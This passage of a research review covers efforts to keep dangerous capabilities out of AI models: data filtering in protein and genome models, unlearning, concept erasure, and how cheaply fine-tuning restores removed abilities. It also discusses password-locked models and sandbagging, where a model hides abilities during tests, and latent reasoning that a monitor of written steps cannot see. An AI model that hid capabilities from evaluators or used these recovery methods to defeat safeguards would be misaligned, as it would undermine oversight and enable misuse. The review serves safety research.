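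All these models are small, but larger ones showed signs of the same ability years ago. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) asked chatbots to write a text that used several skills chosen at random from a list. A list of 100 skills contains about 75 million sets of five, so a model is unlikely to have seen most of them. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at once, and Yu and colleagues calculated that it was probably combining skills in ways that did not occur in its training data. But putting a metaphor next to a logical argument in a paragraph is easier than carrying out a procedure in which every step depends on the one before.

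The follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), adds a stricter test that holds out whole skills as well as combinations, so a model has to combine skills that were absent from its fine-tuning data. According to the paper, dividing the list of skills by category can make the test too easy, because two rhetorical skills may be easier to combine than a rhetorical and a logical one. Dividing by category can also make tests for dangerous combinations too easy, because those combinations may draw on unrelated subjects.

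These results give developers little reason to rely on a model being unable to combine the pieces that were left in. Reinforcement learning on multi-step problems is now a standard way to improve reasoning, so current general-purpose models have probably had the practice that the weaker models in these experiments lacked.

### Combining facts silently

In the experiments above, models could write out intermediate steps. A host can inspect only the written steps, so it matters whether models need to write them. Researchers study this with *two-hop questions*, which require two facts in sequence. For example, answering "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" requires the name of Russ's spouse and then that person's place of birth.

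In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on invented facts. The training data contained every fact by itself, along with two-hop questions that used only some of the facts. They then tested the model on new questions without having it write out its reasoning.

| Did training questions use the first fact? | Did they use the second fact? | Result on new questions |
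|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Clear improvement later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The model could use a fact as the second step only if its training had included a two-hop question that used that fact. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the different roles of the network's layers. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the answer to the first step, and the upper layers must then look up the second fact. When a fact appears by itself in training, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact.

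The researchers then changed the architecture so that text passes through the same layers twice. The model could now use knowledge from the first pass again in the second, and it succeeded on all four kinds of question. Its earlier failure had come from the architecture, not missing knowledge. A developer who relied on that failure as a safeguard could lose the protection by adopting a better architecture, even if the training data stayed the same.

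Longer chains are much harder to learn. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an old language model, on facts about 500 invented people linked by 20 kinds of relation. With 20,000 practice questions, the model answered almost all new two-hop questions correctly. It needed ten times as many to reach 95 per cent accuracy on three-hop questions, and a hundred times as many, or 2 million, for four-hop questions. With 1 million, it answered only 6 per cent of the four-hop questions correctly.

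The main cause was the number of possible sequences of relations, rather than the number of facts in the chain. With 20 relations, there are 400 possible sequences of two and 160,000 of four, and the model has to learn to handle all of them. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops. Training on short chains before longer ones also reduced the amount of data needed. Silent combination is therefore more plausible for a type of question that is very common in training than for an unusual chain of facts from unrelated fields.

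Both studies used very small models. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested larger ones, up to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the models on facts about 693 invented couples and their places of birth, and on worked two-hop questions for 450 of those couples, then asked two-hop questions about the rest. The models recalled the separate facts perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. The researchers tried forcing a model to store the two facts in the right order in its layers, and rewarding it for identifying the spouse internally, but neither helped.

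The models did better in easier conditions. Llama 3 8B answered some questions without writing out its reasoning when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It also answered some when it had learned only the first fact in fine-tuning and had learned the second earlier. For instance, the researchers fine-tuned it on an invented person's favourite programming language and asked who created that language. It correctly recalled more than 99 per cent of the first facts and about 65 per cent of the second. Multiplying these rates gives an expected score of about 64 per cent on combined questions, but it got only about 20 per cent right, roughly a third of that.

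Balesni and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from either result alone. Someone who saw only the failures might conclude that models must write down any harmful plan, but the successes disprove this. Success on questions about real people can also mislead, because the model may have memorised the combined answer. To judge whether a host can catch a dangerous combination, they recommend giving agents complete tasks while another model monitors their written reasoning.

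### Erasing a combination and keeping its parts

Sometimes only the combination is harmful, and every part is too common or too useful to remove. For example, a developer might want an image generator to stop drawing blue triangles but still draw blue circles and red triangles.

*Concept erasure* means changing a trained image model so that it no longer draws a particular thing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) explains where such changes can take effect in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. One component turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and *cross-attention* layers use these to steer the picture as it forms. Some erasure methods change the cross-attention layers, others adjust how strongly the prompt guides the picture, and one retrains the component that turns the prompt into numbers.

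These methods have a fairly clear target in a single concept such as "triangle", but may not in a combination. The model in the experiment by Okawa and colleagues seems to have drawn a blue triangle by using its separate abilities with colour and shape. A model that does this may have no distinct ability to draw blue triangles for these methods to delete.

Under the product rule, a model that gets colour right 90 per cent of the time and shape right 90 per cent of the time draws blue triangles correctly 81 per cent of the time. Cutting its success with blue to 10 per cent lowers its success with blue triangles to 9 per cent, but its success with blue circles also falls to 9 per cent. A method that erased only the combination would lower success with blue triangles to 9 per cent and leave blue circles and red triangles at 81 per cent. To distinguish these two outcomes, an evaluation needs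 a score for the combination and one for each part in other combinations. It should also try different descriptions of the same picture, such as "a three-sided shape the colour of the sky".

Even a method that passed these tests would work more like filtering the model's output than removing its knowledge. The model would still know both parts, so a user might ask for a blue circle and then use an editing tool to change its shape.

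### Keeping training images apart

Companies have publicly accepted a form of advance restriction for child safety. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, developed a set of principles with All Tech Is Human, which promotes responsible technology. The work began in July 2023 in a group that included leading AI companies, according to *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, their comment to the US standards agency NIST. Thorn (2024) announced in April 2024 that Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI had committed to the principles.

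The principles cover the development, deployment and maintenance of generative models. They include a recommendation that developers keep certain kinds of training images separate. A model can combine concepts it learned from different images, so it could otherwise produce abuse material even if its training data contains none.

In the experiment with shapes, no training picture showed a small blue triangle, but the model learned to draw one because its training set contained all the parts. This suggests that keeping two concepts out of the same image would not be enough to stop a model from combining them. A developer would have to leave all images of one concept out of the training data. The model would then lose the harmless uses of those images too, though a company could train separate models for separate purposes.

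The commitments are voluntary and leave companies some discretion. Meta (2024), for example, agreed to apply the principles "as appropriate" and to report on its progress. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended reports every three months. Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* lists Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic as reporting on that schedule, while other companies agreed to report once a year. For Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025), companies that already published relevant transparency reports could use those instead.

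Most of what the public knows about the effect therefore comes from companies' reports on their own work. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the first year, describes "real wins", but a record of steps taken does not show how much separation changed what any model can produce. Measuring that would require pairs of models that differ only in whether one kind of image was left out, like the pairs that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered and unfiltered text. Testing for the illegal material itself raises legal problems, so researchers could instead use two harmless concepts and measure how often each model draws the combination. This would show whether separation works at the scale of a commercial model, but not how many sensitive images a particular company's filter had missed.

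## Restoring a missing capability by further training

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it on the subject its developer left out. A tester who wants to know how well a restriction holds has to do the same and measure how much training it takes to restore the capability. Restoring it shows that the capability was within reach, but as with any elicitation, a failed attempt doesn't rule out that another would succeed.

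*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) explains why a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks a capability. By the paper's definitions, a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of prompts, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would bring out such answers. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. To show that a model lacks a capability, a tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including ones nobody has thought of.

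These definitions cover what a user can get from a hosted model by prompting, but not what fine-tuning can add. An open-weight model may therefore lack a capability by these definitions and still gain it from a short training run.

### Finding abilities that researchers had hidden

A tester who finds no sign of an ability needs to know how often the same methods miss one that is there. Greenblatt and colleagues measured this by deliberately hiding abilities in language models. They trained the models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Without the password, such a model looks incompetent, although its weights hold the ability. The researchers then tried to restore the good answers by fine-tuning the models without the password.

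The main tasks were writing programs, explaining mistakes in programs, solving mathematics problems and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred good answers, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information. Training on one part of a task, such as one branch of mathematics, usually unlocked the other parts too, even when each had its own password.

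The methods were less reliable when the researchers had no good answers to train on. Training on a mediocre model's flawed answers often left performance far below the hidden level, no matter how many answers they used. They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score the model's own attempts. It recovered most of the hidden ability to write programs and explain mistakes, but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model's attempts were so poor that there were few successes to reward. This unreliability is a concern for any ability that exceeds human skill, since nobody could write good answers to train on.

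A password is also an artificial way to hide a capability. In a simple puzzle task, unlocking a model took two to four times as much data if the researchers had locked it from the start of training instead of afterwards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform on tests for other reasons, such as goals that emerged in training. Finding planted abilities is therefore a minimum requirement for an elicitation method. If a method can't do that, its failure to find a dangerous capability is very weak evidence that the model lacks it.

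### Bringing out an ability or teaching a new one

When a restricted model passes a test after fine-tuning, the training may have brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. For example, a model that predicts tides after 50 worked examples may have known how all along or learned from the examples. The type of training doesn't show which happened. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what the model could already do.

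The difference matters because someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with very little data, whereas a new ability requires the missing information. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, make this point and add that the two cases can look identical before fine-tuning, since both models fail the test. They propose to measure how much information a model absorbs during fine-tuning. Their measure adds up the model's loss on each new answer just before it trains on that answer, then subtracts what the same number of answers would cost the finished model:

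excess description length = (sum of losses on new answers) − (number of answers × final loss on unseen answers)

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about tides. At first it guesses, so its loss is 1 bit per answer, and by the end its loss is 0.1 bits per answer. If a latent ability emerges after five answers, the total loss is 5 × 1 + 995 × 0.1 = 104.5 bits. Subtracting the 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 bits it would have lost at its final rate leaves an excess of 4.5 bits. If the model instead improves steadily over the whole set, the average loss is 0.55 bits, the total is 550 bits and the excess is 450 bits, a hundred times as much.

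A low excess doesn't prove that the ability was latent, because some new rules are very simple. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove a great deal of uncertainty about a rule. One example might teach a model to add 1.5 metres to every charted depth, even if it had never done so before. A model may also improve quickly at first because it is learning the answer format. The paper supports the measure with proofs and toy examples, so it is better evidence for the distinction than for how well the measure works on large models.

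A more direct test is to compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget domain. A researcher trains two models in the same way, except that only one sees the domain, and applies unlearning to that one. The researcher then gives both models the same fine-tuning. Anything the never-exposed model achieves must come from the new data and its general knowledge, so if the unlearned model improves faster, it probably retained some knowledge of the domain.

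A model trained on filtered data is already a never-exposed model, apart from whatever the filter missed. It is therefore more useful to compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. That model shows how well the filtered one would have done without the restriction, which is the level it must reach to count as fully recovered.

### Protein models trained without viruses

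In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study that used unfiltered twins throughout. Protein language models learn from chains of amino acids, the units that make up proteins, much as other language models learn from text. Developers usually release the weights of these models, and some rely on data filtering as a safeguard. Virus proteins were the forget domain, and all other proteins were the retain domain.

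The researchers defined six nested sets of proteins. They trained models on data without the four widest sets and used the narrower ones for testing.

| Tier | Proteins in the set | Share of training sequences removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All virus proteins, and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.77% |
| 1 | All virus proteins | 0.88% |
| 2 | Those from viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, such as animals and plants | 0.26% |
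| 3 | Those from viruses that infect humans | 0.11% |
| 4 | Those from human viruses of particular biosecurity concern | Not used as a filter |
| 5 | Those from influenza A | Not used as a filter |

The researchers trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. At the largest size, they trained only an unfiltered model and models without tier 0 and tier 1.

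The researchers tested the models on three tasks. In language modelling, they hid one amino acid at a time and measured how well the model predicted it. In mutation prediction, the model ranked mutations by how plausible they were, and the researchers compared its ranking with laboratory measurements. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the third task, the model predicted which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds.

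Filtering worsened language modelling of virus proteins at every model size. On mutations in virus proteins, its effect was statistically clear only in the two largest models. Removing all virus proteins lowered the average rank correlation by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. The largest model also lost 2.8 percentage points on the folding task.

The filters did little damage to the retain domain. The loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 nats (a unit based on natural logarithms) of the unfiltered model's. A difference of that size changes the probability a model typically assigns to the right amino acid by less than 1 per cent.

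The effect of filtering grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster, but the filtered ones improved too. Between the smallest and largest models, the rank correlation on virus proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with tier 1 removed. The filtered models thus improved 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 60 per cent), compared with 99 per cent as much on non-viral proteins. They had seen no proteins labelled as viral, so they presumably learned something from other proteins that also applies to viruses.

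These averages combine very different results for different viruses. Among families with enough test sequences, a single family accounted for about 78 per cent of the damage to language modelling in the largest model without tier 1. It was also the only family with a clear decline in mutation prediction, and the one that the unfiltered models predicted best. Filtering can't remove knowledge that a model would not have gained anyway, so a small effect on another family may be due more to the unfiltered model's weakness on that family than to the filter.

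Removing more data had diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the tier 0 filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the tier 3 filter but raised the loss on virus proteins only 1.6 times as much. The narrower filters mostly affected the virus families they removed.

### What it cost to restore the models

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld proteins until their scores matched those of their unfiltered counterparts. They measured the computation required in *exaFLOPs*, each a billion billion arithmetic operations. At 3 billion parameters, mutation prediction recovered after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs and language modelling after 14 to 24. Recovering language modelling would take 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, and cost 47 to 79 dollars at 4 dollars an hour. The figures are ranges because the researchers tested each model only at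 intervals, so they know only that recovery happened between two tests.

Chip prices change, so it helps to express recovery cost as a share of the original training. A standard estimate of the operations needed to train a model is

6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to calculate how to adjust the weights. For the largest protein model, this gives 6 × 3 billion × 315 billion = 5.67 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, or 5,670 exaFLOPs. The table compares this with the recovery of language modelling in the models trained without tier 0.

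| Parameters | Original training (exaFLOPs) | Recovery (exaFLOPs) | Recovery as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 284 | 0.29–0.44 | 0.10–0.16% |
| 650 million | 1,229 | 4.1–4.6 | 0.33–0.37% |
| 3 billion | 5,670 | 14–24 | 0.25–0.42% |

The shares are slightly too high, particularly for the smaller models, because the recovery figures include some operations that the simple formula omits.

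Maiwald and colleagues conclude that larger models need a larger share of their original training to recover, the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found for medical text. The table supports this from 150 to 650 million parameters, but the ranges for the two largest models overlap. The absolute amount of training needed clearly rises with model size. If the share stayed at 0.25 to 0.42 per cent for a model that cost 100 million dollars to train, recovery would cost 250,000 to 420,000 dollars, but this estimate extrapolates a long way, from small protein models to large general ones.

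The protein results are compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that language models were more resistant, because the attack in the language-model study used only 0.055 per cent as many tokens as the original training and stopped before full recovery. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that anyone could reverse the filter in that study for less than 100 dollars, but their figure is the price of the same attack, which did not fully restore the capability.

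Fine-tuning restored the average scores, but the fine-tuned model still scored lower than the unfiltered model on some individual mutation tests, by up to 0.136 in rank correlation. At 650 million parameters, fine-tuning also raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats. This was more than filtering had raised it, but far less than the gap on virus proteins that fine-tuning closed.

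Another test suggests that the recovery was more than superficial. The researchers trained the largest models further on laboratory measurements of mutations in both viral and non-viral proteins. On virus proteins not used in that training, the recovered model scored within 0.001 of the unfiltered model, while the still-filtered model scored 0.063 lower. Training on non-viral proteins alone closed 63 per cent of the filtered model's original gap in mutation prediction, so some of what looked like missing knowledge of viruses was a general skill that permitted data could teach. A gap remained, however, because the unfiltered model gained more from the same training.

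The prices also leave out the work of finding and preparing the data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable for proteins, since most of the data is public, but say it may not be for other subjects. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that restoring a model has historically taken time and skill. An attacker without that skill needs more than the money for chips, unless an AI agent can do the work.

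The study has other limits. The researchers trained each model only once, used one architecture and stopped well short of the usual training length for these models. They tried only one kind of fine-tuning, so a more efficient method may exist. Their tests measure how well a model predicts the properties of virus proteins, not anyone's ability to cause harm.

### Evo 2 and the missing twin

Earlier studies of restored biological models are harder to interpret. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect organisms with complex cells from its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on human-infecting viruses from the excluded group, and a control copy on viruses that infect only bacteria.

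*Perplexity* is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Blind guessing among the four letters of a genetic sequence gives a perplexity of 4. On 12 excluded viruses that neither copy had trained on, the median perplexity was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the control copy and 3.55 for the copy trained on other viruses of the excluded kind. The difference between the two copies was not statistically significant.

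Black and colleagues also tested predictions about mutations in a virus that none of the models had seen. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the copy trained on the excluded kind scored 0.59. The original and the control did no better than guessing, and a specialised tool scored 0.8. Black and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can restore some of the excluded ability, and these scores don't support a stronger claim.

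Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested Evo 2 with BioRiskEval, their own set of benchmarks. Fine-tuning for 28.9 H100 hours raised its average rank correlation on mutations in human viruses from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of ESM-2, a protein model whose training data included such viruses. Training on some viruses also improved Evo 2's predictions for their close relatives, but much less for more distant ones.

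Wei and colleagues reached nearly the same correlation, 0.159, without fine-tuning the model. They fitted a simple formula that predicts laboratory measurements from the model's internal activity, and they take the result as evidence that Evo 2 had acquired the knowledge despite the filter. But the formula was fitted using laboratory measurements, and by their figures the same method scored about 0.10 with an ordinary language model that had not been trained on genetic sequences. Only the difference between the two scores can count as evidence of knowledge in Evo 2. Wei and colleagues also caution that all these correlations are modest and don't show that the model poses a real-world threat.

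Maiwald and colleagues criticise the work by Black and colleagues because nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without filtering. BioRiskEval has the same problem. If an unfiltered Evo 2 would have scored 0.17 on the mutation benchmark, then raising the filtered model's score from 0.034 to 0.164 restored 96 per cent of what filtering removed. If it would have scored 0.40, the same rise restored only 36 per cent. ESM-2 can't stand in for an unfiltered Evo 2 because the two models differ in much more than their exposure to viruses.

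### Training against the subject from the start

Filtering a subject out of the training data doesn't make the model resist learning it later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to add such resistance during pretraining, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models on filtered web text and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, inserted a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss on new ones matched that of an unfiltered model.

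| Treatment of the model with 1.03 billion parameters | Fine-tuning needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 |

Restoring the capability took about 20 times as much further training after suppression during pretraining as it did after document filtering alone. At 113 million parameters, it took only 3 times as much, so suppression seems to work better as models grow. Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning to a model already trained on filtered documents, so the table doesn't show that unlearning works better than filtering.

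All these amounts are tiny compared with the model's original training, which used about 20 tokens per parameter, or 21 billion in total. At that scale, 2.09 million tokens is 0.01 per cent of the training and 0.10 million is 0.0005 per cent. One likely reason so little was needed is that the filter left a lot of medicine in the data. Another is that a model can lower its loss on medical papers by learning their style, without learning much medicine.

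The results on medical questions suggest that the style of the papers did matter. Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning until it amounted to 0.08 per cent of pretraining, long after the models had reached the target loss. The suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model trained on filtered documents, though by then it did about as well as the one trained on filtered tokens. Suppression also did slightly more damage to biology than filtering documents alone.

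### Why unlearning usually comes undone faster

Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the subject, and developers usually judge it by the model's answers. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether perfect answers would show that the knowledge was gone. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs in both languages were almost identical, so that the bilingual model appeared from its answers to have forgotten Korean.

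When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster. They repeated the experiment with arithmetic, keeping addition and subtraction while removing multiplication and division, and got the same result. The imitation had changed the models' outputs but left something in the weights that made relearning easy.

They also used *distillation*, training a third model from random weights to imitate the outputs of the never-exposed model. The third model had only these outputs to learn from, so it could not inherit knowledge that remained in the old weights. It relearned at about the same speed as the never-exposed model.

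A developer may be able to strengthen unlearning by first applying an ordinary unlearning method, which suppresses the unwanted ability, and then distilling the resulting model into a new one. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the distilled models relearned much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning, and in some cases nearly as slowly as models trained on filtered data. The results were weaker when the unlearning had damaged useful abilities or left too much of the unwanted one.

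Distilling an unlearned model into a new one takes a lot of computation because it repeats much of the training. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the unlearned model's weights and then repairing the damage by distillation. More noise made the model more resistant to relearning, but the repair took more computation. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 per cent as much computation. It required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. Most of the experiments used very small models and subjects that are easy to separate, such as two languages. A subject that overlaps with useful knowledge could be harder to remove this way.

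The leftover knowledge can return even if nobody is trying to restore it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues studied this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), using questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made a language model forget ten of them, then fine-tuned it on harmless questions and checked whether it could again give the forgotten authors' full names.

One set of harmless questions asked for details about the forgotten authors other than their names, such as where they were born. A second set asked for the full names of different authors. The second set restored the forgotten names much more effectively, even though it included none of them and the first set included some. With one of the three unlearning methods, the second set restored the forgotten names completely.

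Earlier work attributed this kind of recovery mainly to the new training text sharing a topic with the forgotten material. Yoon and colleagues argue that those experiments trained models for more steps on the more relevant texts. With equal training, meaningless filler text restored forgotten Harry Potter trivia about as well as passages about Harry Potter did. They attribute this to sentence structure, because training on text structured like the forgotten answers changes the weights in much the same direction as training on the answers themselves. This suggests that the unlearning had partly suppressed a way of answering and left the names in those answers in place. The names were less likely to return when the researchers reworded the material in many forms before unlearning it.

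Further training on questions about other people could not teach a model names it had never seen. Similarly, training on Wikipedia text restored nothing in the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested. If training on unrelated data does restore knowledge, that is a useful sign that the method hid the knowledge without removing it.

Further training can still restore a missing capability if a developer enforces a keep list by unlearning. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method meant to make a model forget everything outside a chosen subject. After fine-tuning on 400 general-purpose examples, attempts to make the model produce harmful answers succeeded about 40 per cent of the time. The paper recommends the method only where nobody will train the model further, which rules out open-weight release.

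### A decisive test of absence

In most safety tests, researchers look for a harmful ability and report whether they found it. Black and colleagues call for "rule-out" evaluations, sensitive enough to show that a harm is absent or acceptably unlikely. Such a test would need a comparison model trained the same way but on unfiltered data and, for unlearning, another that never saw the material to be unlearned. Researchers would have to train several copies of each, since a single run can't show how much of a difference is due to chance.

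Testers could choose a harmless combination of capabilities that is about as difficult as the dangerous one. They should try to restore the model's ability to do the whole task as well as the missing part, because a model may complete the task without that part, or have every part and fail to combine them. They would supply the missing part in the prompt, give the model search and other tools, fine-tune it on good demonstrations and on harmless text, and use reinforcement learning where they could score the results. They would also combine these methods, because each may fail alone.

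The testers would also have to measure how often they miss a hidden ability. An independent group could hide abilities in some of the models, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, without telling the testers which ones. Even if the testers found all 20 hidden abilities, their true miss rate could be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence (1 − 0.05<sup>1/20</sup>). To bring that limit below 1 per cent, they would have to find about 300 without a miss. The abilities would also need to be hidden in different ways, because a method that works well against passwords may be poor at finding abilities hidden by other means.

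Finally, the testers would set a budget in advance, covering data and expert labour as well as computation, and keep training until the model recovered the capability or the budget ran out. They would publish the model's scores from every stage of the training. A developer could then say, for instance, that a model still scored less than half as high as the unfiltered model after 50,000 dollars and six weeks of expert work.

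## What useful knowledge is lost with the dangerous

Because of entanglement, removing a building block does more damage when it supports more harmless work. Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from answering the harbour question and tests each possible removal on 1,000 harmless questions about boats. Removing the depth of one keel might spoil 1 answer, removing tides might spoil 150, and removing subtraction might spoil 700. Removing the keel's depth does the least damage but also gives the least protection, since a user can supply the depth in one sentence. The best building block to remove would be hard for a user to restore and rarely useful for anything else, but some subjects may have no such building block.

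Useful and dangerous knowledge sometimes seem inseparable only because they appear in the same documents, and filtering single words instead of whole documents can separate them. But if a harmless task and a dangerous one need the same concept, even a perfect filter can't remove it for only the dangerous task.

When Chen and colleagues made their filter more aggressive, the model mainly lost knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. They consider it an open question how precisely a filter can target harmful information. O'Brien and colleagues were more optimistic because their keyword filter did little harm to performance on most benchmarks, and they came to think that filters more often remove too little than too much. But those benchmarks test general abilities, so they could miss a loss that matters only to specialists.

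### How much would a company have to remove?

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained in a post on X why the company had decided against relying on data filtering for chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged that its main advantage is that nobody can trick a model into revealing knowledge it lacks, or get that knowledge by stealing its weights. But he wrote that removing only very specific information had relatively small effects on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful for science.

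Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models did more of their own research with tools. He preferred classifiers that screen requests and answers, which a company can update when someone finds a new way around them. He left open whether filtering might suit other risks, particularly in areas with few legitimate uses.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering study described earlier, welcomed the post but asked for the evidence behind it, since Wei had neither given scores nor described the filters. O'Brien asked how much dangerous ability had fallen compared with related harmless knowledge, and whether the tests used textbook questions or long tasks with tools. He also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, which had prevented most of the damage to general biology knowledge in his own experiments, and whether the company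 had run these experiments at all or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

The two positions may be closer than they seem. The 33 per cent reduction in Anthropic's published experiment was a drop of only 2.9 percentage points, which someone deciding whether to release a model could reasonably call small, though Wei did not say whether he had this experiment in mind. Wei was also asking whether a model with tools would be safe enough to deploy, while O'Brien's strongest results concern what a model knows by itself.

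The evidence from other companies is also mixed. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, O'Brien writes that negative results from OpenAI are hard to reconcile with the positive ones from his group and Anthropic. He calls for more public research, including on how the effects of filtering change with model size. Wei's account is informative insider testimony, but outsiders can't check it until a company publishes such a comparison for a leading model.

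### Did Anthropic filter Claude Opus 4?

In the online discussion of Wei's post, a commenter claimed that Anthropic had already filtered the training data of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to keep the model below the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The commenter said the model had not ended up clearly below it. ASL-3 is a set of stricter safeguards that Anthropic requires for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

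Anthropic's own documents confirm only the last part. Its *System Card* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards and applied them as a precaution. The card lists "deduplication and classification" among the methods used to filter training data but does not specify what the classifiers looked for. Anthropic uses the same phrase for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much later model, so the wording reveals little about any particular filter.

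A table in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the measures the company relied on to prevent misuse of Opus 4. Under layered defences, it lists classifiers, monitoring, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and threat intelligence, but no filtering of training data. Anthropic may have filtered the data without counting it among these defences.

The test results don't settle the question either. Opus 4 outperformed experts on 17 of 33 specialist knowledge questions, compared with 18 for two earlier Claude models, but it did better than its predecessors on several longer tasks. A filter could produce that pattern, but Anthropic considers the scores unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. The company also gave the model search and research tools for its knowledge tests, so a filter could have removed a lot of knowledge from the weights with little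 effect on the results.

OpenAI has been more explicit about an open-weight model it released in 2025. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it reused filters from GPT-4o to filter the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The statement does not show how much the filtering achieved.

### A fuller model for registered users

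O'Brien suggested that a company could avoid much of this loss by offering two models. It would pretrain one model on filtered data and release it to the public. He thought this model might be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate, which would be enough for more than 99 per cent of users. The company would then train a copy further on the removed material and offer that copy only to people who had registered in advance, such as biologists.

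Suppose that 10,000 of a service's million users need the removed subject for legitimate work, and that registration approves 90 per cent of them. If the company offered only a filtered model, all 10,000 would lose something they need, but adding a fuller model for registered users would reduce that number to 1,000. The benefit depends on how many people need the knowledge and how well the company can identify them. If half of all users needed it, the company would have to check half a million people, and access to the fuller model would hardly be restricted.

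Anthropic already gives some users special access in a different way. According to Anthropic, an organisation can apply for exemptions from certain classifiers if it has an established relationship with the company and passes checks on its legitimacy, security and past conduct. The company continues to monitor the organisation's use. Exempt and ordinary users both get a model that holds the sensitive knowledge, and only the screening differs. In O'Brien's proposal, the public model's weights would lack that knowledge, so even someone who bypassed all the screening could not get it from the model.

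A company that keeps several models has to store and run each one, even if few people use it, and repeat the safety tests for each. The number of models also grows quickly if different users need different subjects. With four sensitive subjects, there are 16 possible combinations (2<sup>4</sup>), because each subject can be present or absent. Training a separate model from scratch for every combination would be far too expensive.

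### Training a part that can be deleted

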